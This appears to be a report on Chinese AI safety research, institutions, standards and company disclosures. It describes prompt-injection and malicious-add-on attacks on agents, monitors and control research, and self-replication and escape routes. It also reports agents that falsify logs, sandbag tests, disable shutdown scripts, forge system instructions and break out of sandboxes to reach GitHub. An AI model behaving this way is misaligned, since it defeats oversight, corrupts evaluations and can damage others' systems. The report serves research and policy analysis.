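An AI agent can delete files or send money itself, whereas a chatbot's dangerous advice does harm only if a person acts on it. Chinese researchers were already studying agents, but the subject became urgent in early 2026 when OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that people run on their own computers or in the cloud, spread quickly in China. Concordia AI describes a series of official warnings from February onwards, including one about web pages with hidden instructions that make OpenClaw leak data. Tsinghua and the fintech company Ant Group responded with a security framework, and the Beijing AI Safety Institute responded with an audit tool.

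Huang Minlie's group at Tsinghua builds benchmarks for agent safety. To test an agent, researchers give it a task and a set of tools, record each step, and check whether it did anything unsafe. They look at the steps as well as the final answer because an agent can produce a perfect report after reading private emails to write it. Huang has also co-authored a paper, cited by Ji and colleagues, with Jacob Steinhardt, Ethan Perez and Samuel Bowman, who are well-known safety researchers in the US.

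Shanghai AI Lab's ATBench, described in AI Safety in China, is a recent example of such a benchmark. It contains 500 recorded agent interactions, all checked by people, that involve about 1,575 tools. The lab released it with AgentDoG, small models that monitor an agent and identify where a risk came from, how the agent failed and what damage could follow. The team claims that AgentDoG explains why an agent went wrong better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro do. Since the same team produced both the monitor and the benchmark, other groups should test this claim on agents and failures that the team didn't choose.

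At Fudan, a team around Yang Min, who heads the computer science department, has worked on how to build the test environments. Writing a realistic fake office by hand takes a long time. A language model can generate one quickly, but its output may still include a file that the agent deleted two steps earlier. In the team's AutoControl Arena, ordinary program code keeps track of files, databases and the output of tools, while a language model writes the emails and conversations.

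The Fudan researchers found that weaker agents mostly did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised harmful actions as legitimate work. If so, a developer who counts visible accidents could see fewer of them as models improve and wrongly conclude that the models are getting safer.

A team at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile found something similar when it gave ten leading models dilemmas in which an agent could finish its task only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten had misalignment rates above 65%. Some agents falsified logs and hid errors when the scenario suggested that someone might shut them down. Others broke safety rules to serve the person they were working for. Models with stronger reasoning were no better behaved, and they broke the rules more openly and justified doing so.

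The 65% figure measures how agents behave under strong pressure, not how often they misbehave in ordinary work. The researchers designed every scenario so that honest behaviour meant failing the task, and most real tasks aren't like that. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) raises a related objection to deception research in general. It reviews seven studies and rates the evidence as only "weakly plausible", mainly because most of them prompt or strongly guide the model towards deceiving. It is still unknown whether models become deceptive without such guidance.

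Other Chinese groups study how to attack agents and how to limit the damage. *SkillJect* describes an attack that hides malicious code in the add-on packages that coding agents use. It worked 95% of the time, compared with 11% for a cruder version. Researchers at Tianjin University built a system called AIR that detects when an agent has caused an incident, guides the agent through the clean-up and writes a new rule to prevent similar failures. They report success rates above 90% for each stage. The incidents AIR can detect are presumably easier cases than the well-disguised actions in Fudan's tests, so it would be useful to try AIR on those tests.

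### Fudan's self-replication studies

Yang Min's group has also tested whether AI systems built on language models can set up working copies of themselves without human help. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), by Pan, Dai and colleagues, reported that some can.

It isn't clear how much this adds to the case for worrying about loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative". Only two studies met its criteria, and their results conflict.

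Copying is also the easy part of an escape. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, so an agent that does this on a machine where it has the files and the necessary permissions has performed routine system administration. To escape human control, it would also need to find other computers with enough memory, gain access to them and keep running while people tried to shut it down. If the experimenters asked for the copy, the result shows that the agent can copy itself but gives no reason to expect it to do so unasked. Version 1.5 of the Shanghai evaluations comes closer to a harder test by giving the agent limited resources and repeatedly threatening it with termination.

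### Zeng Yi and human–AI co-alignment

Zeng Yi, who signed the public warnings of 2023, leads a group that works on a wider range of questions than the others. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one of his recent papers, presents a framework for evaluating frontier risks. The paper has 21 authors and five affiliations: the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, a Beijing key laboratory for "safe AI and superalignment", the BrainCog Lab at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the academy's university, and an organisation called Long-term AI. Zeng lists all five after his own name, so a reader who saw them separately could easily mistake one group for five.

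Zeng is also known for proposing human–AI co-alignment, in which people and AI systems would adapt to each other over time and work out shared values for living together. Most alignment researchers instead take human values as given and try to make AI systems follow them. Co-alignment is attractive partly because human values change, and it would be bad if a very capable system permanently enforced those of 2026.

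It is hard to tell when co-alignment has gone wrong. If people come to agree with an AI system after years of talking to it, they may have learned something or it may have manipulated them, and their agreement looks the same in both cases. This worry is more than theoretical, because newer models were better at changing opinions in the Shanghai persuasion tests. Safe RLHF has a narrower aim, but researchers can measure whether it succeeded. To do the same for co-alignment, they need a standard for judging values that doesn't shift along with them.

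### How the topics compare with those in the US and UK

Chinese and Western researchers now work on many of the same problems. FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) summarizes a December meeting where more than 300 researchers discussed deception, jailbreaks, sabotage and models that game their evaluations. All of these topics except sabotage have close counterparts in Chinese work on deception, robustness and reward gaming. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting in May, emphasizes autonomous agents and misuse more than the 2025 edition did and cites Fudan's self-replication paper.

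The differences are harder to establish, because nobody seems to have counted topics in the same way for both sides. One rough method is to look at how Western companies divide up their safety teams. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a survey by the consultancy Arb Research, lists Google DeepMind's. Some do work that is common in China, such as evaluating dangerous capabilities and defending against jailbreaks. Others cover subjects that are hard to find among the Chinese papers:

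- Amplified oversight: using AI to help people judge work that they could not check unaided.
- Control: arranging safeguards so that a model can't do serious damage even if it works against its developers.
- Automated alignment research: having AI systems do part of the safety research.

The San Diego workshop also discussed safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular system is safe enough to use. AgentDoG and AIR come closest to control research, since both monitor an agent while it works. But control researchers assume that the model may be trying to evade the monitor, whereas AIR mainly deals with the consequences after an agent has failed.

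Interpretability research is less scarce in China than it was when Concordia AI surveyed the field in 2024. The SafeWork-R1 team examined the model's internal representations to see how it handles safety, and in March 2026 Shanghai AI Lab published a paper on the "mechanistic origin" of moral indifference in language models. But in China, interpretability is more often one part of a project on another topic than the work of a permanent team like DeepMind's.

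The lists also exclude different things. The survey leaves out misuse, general capability evaluations and automated cybersecurity, all of which matter to the Shanghai evaluations. Concordia AI counts a Chinese paper on cyberattacks as safety research, but the survey would omit a British one. Comparing the two lists directly would therefore make China look more focused on misuse than it is.

What researchers have access to probably explains much of the rest of this pattern. University groups, which are the majority in China, can fine-tune a small model or run a benchmark on a modest budget. The Peking experiments used models with up to 13 billion parameters, and AgentDoG comes in sizes from 4 to 8 billion. Control and amplified oversight are most useful to a company that runs powerful agents internally and can change how it deploys them. A professor can write about these methods but usually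 has no such deployment to study. China also has good testing infrastructure. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes Shanghai AI Lab's OpenCompass as a widely used evaluation platform.

Government demand also influences what researchers study. In spring 2024, *The State of AI Safety in China* reported growing work on making models forget dangerous knowledge, on misuse in biology and chemistry, and on whether models seek power. Two years later, after the OpenClaw warnings, researchers published many papers on agents, and TC260 published a 90-page report that maps 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards. Most of those threats are practical, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. Officials have shown less interest in research on systems that might resist human control. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the danger but gave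 it medium-to-low priority because it thought the risk unlikely in the near term. That ranking predates the government's May 2026 notice on agents, so researchers who want to study loss of control may now find more official interest.

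## State-backed institutes and standards bodies

The British and American governments set up AI safety institutes that between them test models, do research, help write standards and deal with foreign counterparts. In China, several older institutions share that work. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* matched them to those functions in October 2024. It classed Shanghai AI Lab under research, testing and international cooperation, and TC260 under standards. It included Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) and the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) mainly as points of contact for foreigners. CnAISDA launched four months later and brought most of these institutions together without taking over their jobs. The right body to approach therefore depends on the purpose, and CnAISDA is often the wrong choice even though it calls itself China's AI safety institute.

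### Laboratories and testing bodies

Shanghai AI Lab is the place to start for tests of severe risks. In July 2025 the lab and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework and the first of the lab's evaluations. The lab used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, which makes it easier for foreign testers to repeat the work. AI Frontiers considers this a significant step but says the field is still much less mature in China than in Britain or the US. The lab has government backing but isn't a regulator, so it can't make a company hand over a model before release. It also trains its own models, so it has an interest in how rival models score.

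CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whose responsibilities include helping the AI industry grow, and it has the closest ties to companies. The industry alliance attached to it collected the voluntary safety pledges of December 2024. In February 2026 CAICT added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark. It doesn't name the models in its published results, so the results are more useful for following the industry as a whole than for judging one product.

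BAAI mostly brings people together. Its annual conference attracts Chinese and foreign scientists, and it has worked with Singapore on red-teaming. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that BAAI has also evaluated models for safety, but that the quality of such tests in China is sometimes unclear. In March 2025 the US government put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars organisations under US jurisdiction from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The listing doesn't forbid non-commercial contact, but it is hard to say which technical exchanges are allowed, and many Americans will prefer to avoid contact.

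Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, or Beijing-AISI, is roughly a safety institute for the city of Beijing. It doesn't represent the country, though foreigners could easily mistake it for the national institute. Singer and colleagues write that it appears to evaluate Chinese models. In March 2026 Zeng also chaired a meeting of the AI committee of the World Internet Conference, a China-based international organisation, and presented the year's plan for its AI safety programme, which he co-leads (World Internet Conference, 2026).

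### Policy advice at Tsinghua

I-AIIG studies how to regulate AI and advises officials. Its head, Xue Lan, is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired the science ministry's advisory committee that published ethical norms in 2021, including a call to always keep AI under human control. He later led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions that treats AI safety as a global public good.

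The institute is a good route to people who talk to both governments. Early in 2026 it helped organise a workshop on handling crises caused by advanced AI. This was a Track 2 meeting, where experts don't formally represent their governments. Concordia AI lists the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups among the other hosts. Xiao Qian, I-AIIG's vice-dean, wrote in September that China and the US were starting to agree at least on the importance of AI safety. The Chinese version of the article is Xiao (2026), *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*. I-AIIG can recommend rules to officials or explain them to foreigners, but it can't issue them, and it doesn't test models.

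### CnAISDA: a voice abroad

People usually trace CnAISDA to the Third Plenum of July 2024, where the Communist Party's leaders set out their economic and social plans for the next five years. The plenum's decision called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" but didn't specify which risks it meant. The official explanation mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official from Jiangsu province went further in the People's Daily, calling for research on frontier safety technology and the controllability of general-purpose models. Many observers expected a domestic institute that would test such models.

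Some scientists had begun to push for an institute before the plenum. At BAAI's conference in June, several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically when the physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea, and Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month. According to Singer and colleagues, rival groups seemed to be competing after the plenum to become China's AI safety institute. New institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites claiming to represent a Chinese safety institute. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations with a name close to the one CnAISDA eventually took.

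I-AIIG and the Shanghai Qizhi Institute hosted CnAISDA's launch in February 2025, alongside the AI summit in Paris. CnAISDA is a coalition, so the government did not have to choose a single institution. Its members include Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. The most surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which sits under the industry ministry and has done little work on AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent the "development" part of CnAISDA's name.

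CnAISDA has prominent people attached to it but seems to have few resources of its own. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been its main public spokesperson. Its website also lists Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zhou Bowen, Zeng Yi, Wei Kai of CAICT and Xu Wei of Tsinghua. In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues could identify no staff, research teams or budget belonging to CnAISDA itself, whereas the British institute started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 staff. CnAISDA's address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. Its website existed only in English, which suggests that it was not set up to supervise Chinese companies.

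This is why Singer and colleagues describe CnAISDA mainly as China's representative in international discussions. It lets China join conversations among safety institutes without putting new requirements on Chinese developers. Its name also varies with the audience. The English name puts "safety" before "development", while the Chinese name reverses the order and calls the body a "network" rather than an "association".

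The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris addresses severe risks. Its six proposals include scientific agreement on red lines and more investment in safety technology. The English and Chinese versions differ slightly. The English version proposes "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, which would require someone to decide in advance what level of danger is unacceptable. The Chinese version proposes only early warning about such systems.

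Singer and colleagues' description was still accurate after the World AI Conference in July 2025. CnAISDA hosted panels there, and companies renewed their safety pledge under its name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek didn't sign this time. By then, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, had publicly confirmed that the government backed CnAISDA.

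The description probably still holds in late 2026. During the year, the new domestic work on AI safety went to other institutions. TC260 set up an AI safety working group, and CAICT expanded its tests. This evidence is indirect, and CnAISDA may have hired people since 2025. CnAISDA's role abroad also looks less secure, because TC260's latest framework names only the World AI Cooperation Organization as an example of a platform for international cooperation. Premier Li Qiang announced China's support for creating that organisation in July 2025, five months after CnAISDA's launch.

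### TC260 and its AI safety working group

TC260 is the most useful body to follow for anyone who wants to know what Chinese companies will soon have to do. It is a committee of the national standards administration and writes its AI safety frameworks under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Until 2026, a group that also covered quantum computing and other new technologies handled most of its AI safety work. On 20 March that year, TC260 announced a separate AI Safety Working Group (WG9).

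Zhou Bowen chairs it. At the first meeting, on 31 March, he called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. With mutual recognition, developers could avoid repeating tests in each market, and Chinese and foreign testers would have a practical reason to agree on methods.

The four vice-chairs suggest a different emphasis. One is Wei Kai of CAICT, and the others come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. People with these backgrounds are likely to be good at questions such as which files an agent may open, but work on whether a model hides its abilities from testers may depend more on Zhou.

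TC260's priorities for 2026, published on 4 April, also lean towards practical matters:

- grading AI applications by security risk
- assessing how mature an organisation's safety capabilities are
- services that imitate human companions
- agent safety
- guardrails, meaning the filters and controls placed around a model
- data security and personal information

Agent safety and guardrails are the topics most relevant to severe risks, and WG9 has plenty of people to work on them. More than 350 representatives of over 200 organisations attended its second meeting in May and discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). The committee can draft a standard, but regulators are responsible for enforcing it.

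### Loss of control in the three frameworks

TC260 has published an edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The first edition treated loss of control as a future possibility and described a scenario in which an AI copies itself and seeks power.

The second edition made the scenario more specific by adding a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before the AI starts to gather resources, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" also became one of the framework's general principles, and an expert commentary on the CAC's website connected it to threats to human survival. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also notes growing concern about the abuse of open-source models. *Framework seeks to keep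 AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that the second edition covered risks over an AI system's whole life cycle, whereas the first was closer to a static list.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, relies much more on things that have already happened. Under the safety risks of models, in the same list as made-up facts, it includes models that take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive testers, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. A separate box gives examples from industry reports:

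- Some models kept working after a user told them to stop, and changed or disabled the script that was meant to shut them down.
- Some noticed that they were in a test and deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done.
- Some broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

The last example closely resembles the attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, which Chinese state media covered widely. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes a model harder to interrupt and its test results harder to trust. *Technical Countermeasures* reached a similar conclusion about testing in 2021, but had to rely on Bostrom's thought experiments.

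The preface also discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. TC260 writes that AI has already shown signs of this self-accelerating trend, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. The principle on preventing loss of control now names agents that behave uncontrollably as a prominent risk and calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

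A new appendix on agents covers more ordinary precautions. Each agent should have its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and a person should approve its high-risk actions. When an organisation retires an agent, it should cancel its credentials and stop any processes still running. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, compares these steps to how a company hires, supervises and dismisses staff. They would stop many accidents but would do less against a model that is good at deceiving the person who approves its actions.

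Overall, the frameworks have moved from warning about a single scenario, in which AI may one day seek power, towards listing faults that engineers can look for, such as a model editing its shutdown script. Developers can do more with such a list, though someone mainly worried about superintelligence might see the change as a loss of ambition.

### What is binding

None of the three frameworks is law. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, called the new edition a yardstick in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Regulators can measure a company against it but can't punish the company just for ignoring it. Wen also expects companies that follow it to gain users' trust. Companies therefore have some reason to comply, but the framework isn't evidence of what they already do.

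The binding rules mostly concern other risks. The 2023 regulation on generative AI requires providers to assess their services, mainly for politically sensitive content. Most new models for the public must go through registration and testing before release (Kyle Chan, *China is scared of AI*, 2026). China also requires labels on AI-generated content. Legislators added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, but it sets out what the government will do, such as supporting research and improving risk monitoring (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #23*).

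The code of a national standard shows its legal status. GB alone means that the standard is compulsory, GB/T that it is recommended, and GB/Z that it is only guidance. For example, GB/Z 185-2026, a 2026 standard on the identity of agents, is only guidance. The first national standards on AI security, completed in 2025, focused on current harms rather than frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*.

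The position on agents is less settled. The May 2026 policy sets out duties for developers and says users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions, according to The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper. Reports call the document both guidelines and rules, so it is hard to tell what would happen to a company that didn't comply. The mandatory standard on agent safety now being drafted should be clearer. Brian Tse of Concordia AI says it would be the first of its kind in the world.

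It would also be a change of approach for the CAC. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the CAC as slow to issue new binding law since its rules on generative AI, and as keeping its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

### How seriously the state takes severe risks

Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference for the first time in July 2026. He told officials to pay close attention to AI's intrinsic and derivative risks and said AI should "always remain under human control". He also mentioned "loss of control", according to Chan. Intrinsic and derivative risks are two of the three categories in TC260's framework, which suggests Xi's speechwriters know the committee's work.

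Standards bodies also take phrases from the Party's leaders. In April 2025 the Politburo, a small group of the Party's top leaders, held a study session on AI, and the official summary included calls for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The new framework uses almost the same words in its principle on loss of control. Chinese committees routinely repeat what the leaders have said, so this isn't strong evidence of conviction. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, was more specific on 1 September, urging particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems.

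Two weeks later, Chinese state media and the foreign ministry reacted with hostility when Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other American executives called for slower frontier AI development. Global Times, a state newspaper, called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, spoke of "fearmongering", according to CNA. The next day, however, Guo said that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

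The rejection is weak evidence that Beijing doesn't take the risks seriously. The Trump administration also rejected a slowdown, partly on the grounds that China wouldn't slow down. A government that feared losing control of AI could still refuse a pause proposed by its rivals' top companies, especially if it expected the pause to preserve their lead.

The growth-first policy is better evidence. In its new framework, TC260 writes that development and safety deserve equal weight, but in the same sentence it calls promoting innovation the first priority. This is consistent with the binding rules, which are strict about political content but contain little on severe risks. China's conduct in negotiations has also raised doubts. One analyst told Axios that Beijing had used earlier talks mainly to gather information about the US and had often sent diplomats without technical expertise (*Trump's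 China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations considers China's willingness to make and keep strong commitments low (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*).

Chan thinks both governments are worried, but about different things. In his account, Chinese policymakers are most concerned about deepfakes of leaders, forbidden answers about Taiwan, children who depend on chatbots, and unrest that could threaten the Party. They think runaway self-improvement is a long way off, partly because Chinese companies have less computing power, so they pay less attention to it.

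Official statements support much of this. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote an essay on six main risks of AI, including a threat to the political regime (Rao 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Chen also called American models a danger to China's critical infrastructure. TC260's framework lists export controls by "individual countries", which an American reader would call trade policy, among the safety risks of AI because they could cut off the supply of chips and software.

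Chan's claim about self-improvement is harder to reconcile with the new framework, whose preface describes the trend as already visible. The drafters may be ahead of the leadership. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that Chinese leaders had put AI safety up for discussion but hadn't made up their minds about it.

Kendra Schaefer, who follows technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, argued on the Trivium China Podcast that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Her view fits the evidence best because it explains why the same government can, within a few weeks, draft a compulsory standard for agents and dismiss a slowdown. It also means that foreigners will probably make more progress by discussing how to test agents than by asking China to build fewer.

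The agent standard will be a good test of this view. TC260's content rules specify how many samples companies must check and what share must pass. If the standard sets equally precise tests for agents that evade shutdown or deceive their users, companies will have to deal with severe risks. If it covers only passwords and permissions, the sceptics will have a stronger case. A serious accident could also change official priorities, though Schaefer thinks China's conduct during the COVID-19 pandemic suggests it would withhold information about what had happened.

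### Which institution for which purpose

Several of these institutions share people. Zhou Bowen, for instance, runs Shanghai AI Lab, chairs WG9 and appears on CnAISDA's website, so an introduction to one institution can lead to the others.

| Purpose | Institution | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Compare methods for testing severe risks | Shanghai AI Lab | Can't compel companies to take part, and builds models itself |
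| Follow what the industry ministry wants from companies | CAICT | Publishes results without model names |
| Find out what companies may soon have to do | TC260, especially WG9 | Drafts standards but doesn't enforce them |
| Meet AI scientists in Beijing | BAAI | On the US Entity List |
| Discuss regulation with people who advise the government | I-AIIG at Tsinghua | Has no authority to make rules |
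| Work with Zeng Yi on evaluation and governance | Beijing-AISI | Belongs to the city, not the national government |
| Invite a Chinese counterpart to a meeting of safety institutes | CnAISDA | Had no visible staff, budget or testing programme in 2025 |

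## Safety work at Chinese AI companies and outside tests of their models

China's binding rules don't require developers to test new models for severe risks or to publish the results. Outsiders who want to know how careful a company is therefore depend on what it chooses to publish and on the few organisations that test its models independently.

Evidence of safety work at these companies varies a lot in strength. Many companies write that a model had rigorous safety training, which readers can't check. A score for a named model on a named test is more useful, especially if it comes out by launch, when customers can still take it into account. A decision that requires the company to give something up, such as holding back a finished model, is stronger evidence still.

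Results from outside testers usually deserve more trust than a company's own, because a company can choose which results to show. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, rated its model GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. The US government's AI testing body, CAISI, then tested the model on software tasks it had written itself, so the answers couldn't have leaked into the training data. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on them than the older Opus 4.6. CAISI was testing capability, but a company can also choose safety tests that flatter its model.

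### The voluntary commitments

The 17 companies that signed the pledge of December 2024 promised, among other things, to red-team their models and to be open about what the models can and can't do. The Seoul commitments, which the pledge closely follows, also asked each developer to publish a framework for severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that evaluates frontier models, describes what such frameworks usually contain: how the company will try to bring out a model's full abilities in testing, when it will test (usually during training, before deployment and after deployment), and under what conditions it would halt development or deployment. METR listed twelve companies with published policies in 2025, none of them from mainland China.

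AI Frontiers judged in October 2025 that companies worldwide had complied unevenly with the Seoul commitments and that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled them. The Chinese pledge also has no enforcement, and signing it seems to be a poor guide to a company's openness. DeepSeek did not join other companies in renewing the pledge in July 2025, but Colville now considers the company the most open Chinese developer about what its agents do wrong in training.

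A written safety threshold lets outsiders notice when a company has crossed it, but most Chinese developers haven't published one. Publishing a framework wouldn't prove that a company is careful. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the reviewers credit American developers with fuller frameworks than before, but complain that some still lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

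### Reward hacking in the companies' papers

Chinese companies publish much more about reward hacking, a practical problem for anyone who trains agents. Suppose a company trains an agent to fix bugs in public software and scores it with automatic tests. Someone may already have posted the right fix on GitHub, the code-sharing site. If the agent's sandbox (the closed-off environment where it works) has any route to the internet, downloading that fix can be the quickest way to a high score. Training then rewards the agent for looking outside the sandbox, so it will probably do so more often.

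Colville repeatedly found this behaviour in the technical papers that Chinese companies published in 2026. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek all reported agents that used the network access in their sandboxes to look for answers elsewhere. DeepSeek's model reached GitHub through other channels after the company had denied it access. It also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down some of DeepSeek's internal systems. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems in early testing because more capable agents "explore more aggressively".

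In late September Alibaba Token Hub, the business group that includes the Qwen team, published a comparison of which models would try to leave the sandbox to get answers. It tested Alibaba's own Qwen3.8 alongside models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try, but Qwen3.8 made attempts too. Alibaba competes with Z.ai, so it would be good if someone else repeated the test. The finding about Qwen3.8 is easier to believe, because Alibaba gained nothing obvious by reporting its own model's attempts.

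The Alibaba team did not measure whether any attempt succeeded. This omission matters a great deal for judging the danger to other people, but less for judging alignment, because success depends largely on how well the engineers built the sandbox.

According to Colville, none of the papers describes an agent that broke out of a properly configured sandbox or harmed an outside party's systems, and no outside evaluator has produced evidence of such a case. This is mildly reassuring, but some of the papers omit relevant information. MiniMax has written candidly about reward hacking in mathematical proofs and in realistic chatbots, but not about whether its agents try to leave their sandboxes. Moonshot described its trouble controlling Kimi K3 but did not mention searches for outside answers. In August, the American start-up Frontier Security tested Kimi K3 in a misconfigured sandbox that could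 reach a short list of websites, and the model went straight to GitHub.

### Delayed weights, cyber limits and a new department

In August 2026, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache projects. Z.ai also invited open-source maintainers to have a GLM model scan their code for bugs.

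The delay gives maintainers time to find flaws with Z.ai's help, and users time to install the repairs, before attackers can download the model. But many organisations install repairs slowly, and some software will have flaws because nobody scanned it. A longer delay would help with slow installation but not with unscanned software. Z.ai acknowledged that it can't control how people modify the weights once they are public.

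Refusals can also hurt defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because guardrails prevented leading American models from helping. This is a good argument for letting trusted defenders use a capable model with fewer restrictions, but a weaker one for giving that model to everyone.

Colville notes that Tang Jie of Z.ai has said the company is aiming for superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, so one delayed release does not show that Z.ai is cautious in general.

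Concordia AI reported in October that Moonshot has limited what Kimi will do in offensive cyber work. How well such limits work depends on where the company applies them. If Moonshot filters requests on its own website and programming interface, users there can't remove the filter, but it doesn't apply to downloaded copies of an open model. If Moonshot trains the model to refuse, downloaded copies will refuse too, but further training can weaken the refusals, as Peking University researchers found in their experiments on elasticity. Once a company publishes a model's weights, even both methods together may not stop a determined attacker.

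The new department at ByteDance is harder to assess. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a top-level unit, equal in rank to ByteDance's model laboratory Seed and its video app Douyin. Its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The unit reportedly grew out of a data team from 2023, and TechNode lists its tasks as finding, generating and cleaning training data, setting standards and evaluating quality.

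Cleaning data can be safety work, because a small share of bad examples can make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects. But nothing in that list concerns dangerous capabilities or loss of control, and the head's background suggests experience with content moderation. The department's rank gives it a chance to influence product decisions. It would be a good sign if the department published a test result or delayed a launch.

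### What the SemiAnalysis count measures

SemiAnalysis tried to measure openness across the industry with a count of 857 releases from nine companies, which The Indian Express lists as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. SemiAnalysis counted a safety result only if it could match the result to a specific model. Results on harmful output, jailbreaks, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities qualified, but a general claim that the company had tested the model or trained it for safety did not.

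| SemiAnalysis finding | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result for the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

Another 13 releases were in neither group, the 31 with a result or the 813 with no disclosure. Presumably they came with some safety information, but it was too general to count or SemiAnalysis couldn't tie it to one model.

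The count measures disclosure, so it can't show how many models the companies tested. They must have run at least some content tests that they never published, because China requires checks before release. The 813 would include any model that a company tested thoroughly in private, along with any it never tested.

The percentage also depends on what counts as a release. The nine companies had 857 releases, or about 95 each, so the total almost certainly includes many small models and minor variants. If a company releases a model in ten sizes and publishes a safety test of only the largest, and each size counts as a release, it has disclosed results for 10% of its releases, even though the largest may pose most of the risk. It would be more informative to count only each company's most capable models, or to weight models by how many people use them.

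Late disclosure is also common, since 22 of the 31 results appeared only after launch. For example, DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, but its *Nature* paper with a detailed safety evaluation came out in September. In the paper, DeepSeek rated the model's safety as moderate on its own, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and higher when combined with the company's separate risk-control system. By then, people who had downloaded R1 in January had been running it for eight months, possibly without such a system.

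SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model along with public dangerous-capability tests that covered cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding is more troubling and doesn't depend on the choice of denominator. Shanghai AI Lab has tested Chinese companies' models for some of these risks as an outside tester.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches, but nobody seems to have applied the same method to all their releases since 2021. The American share would probably be higher, but it would still be well below 100% if the count included every minor version.

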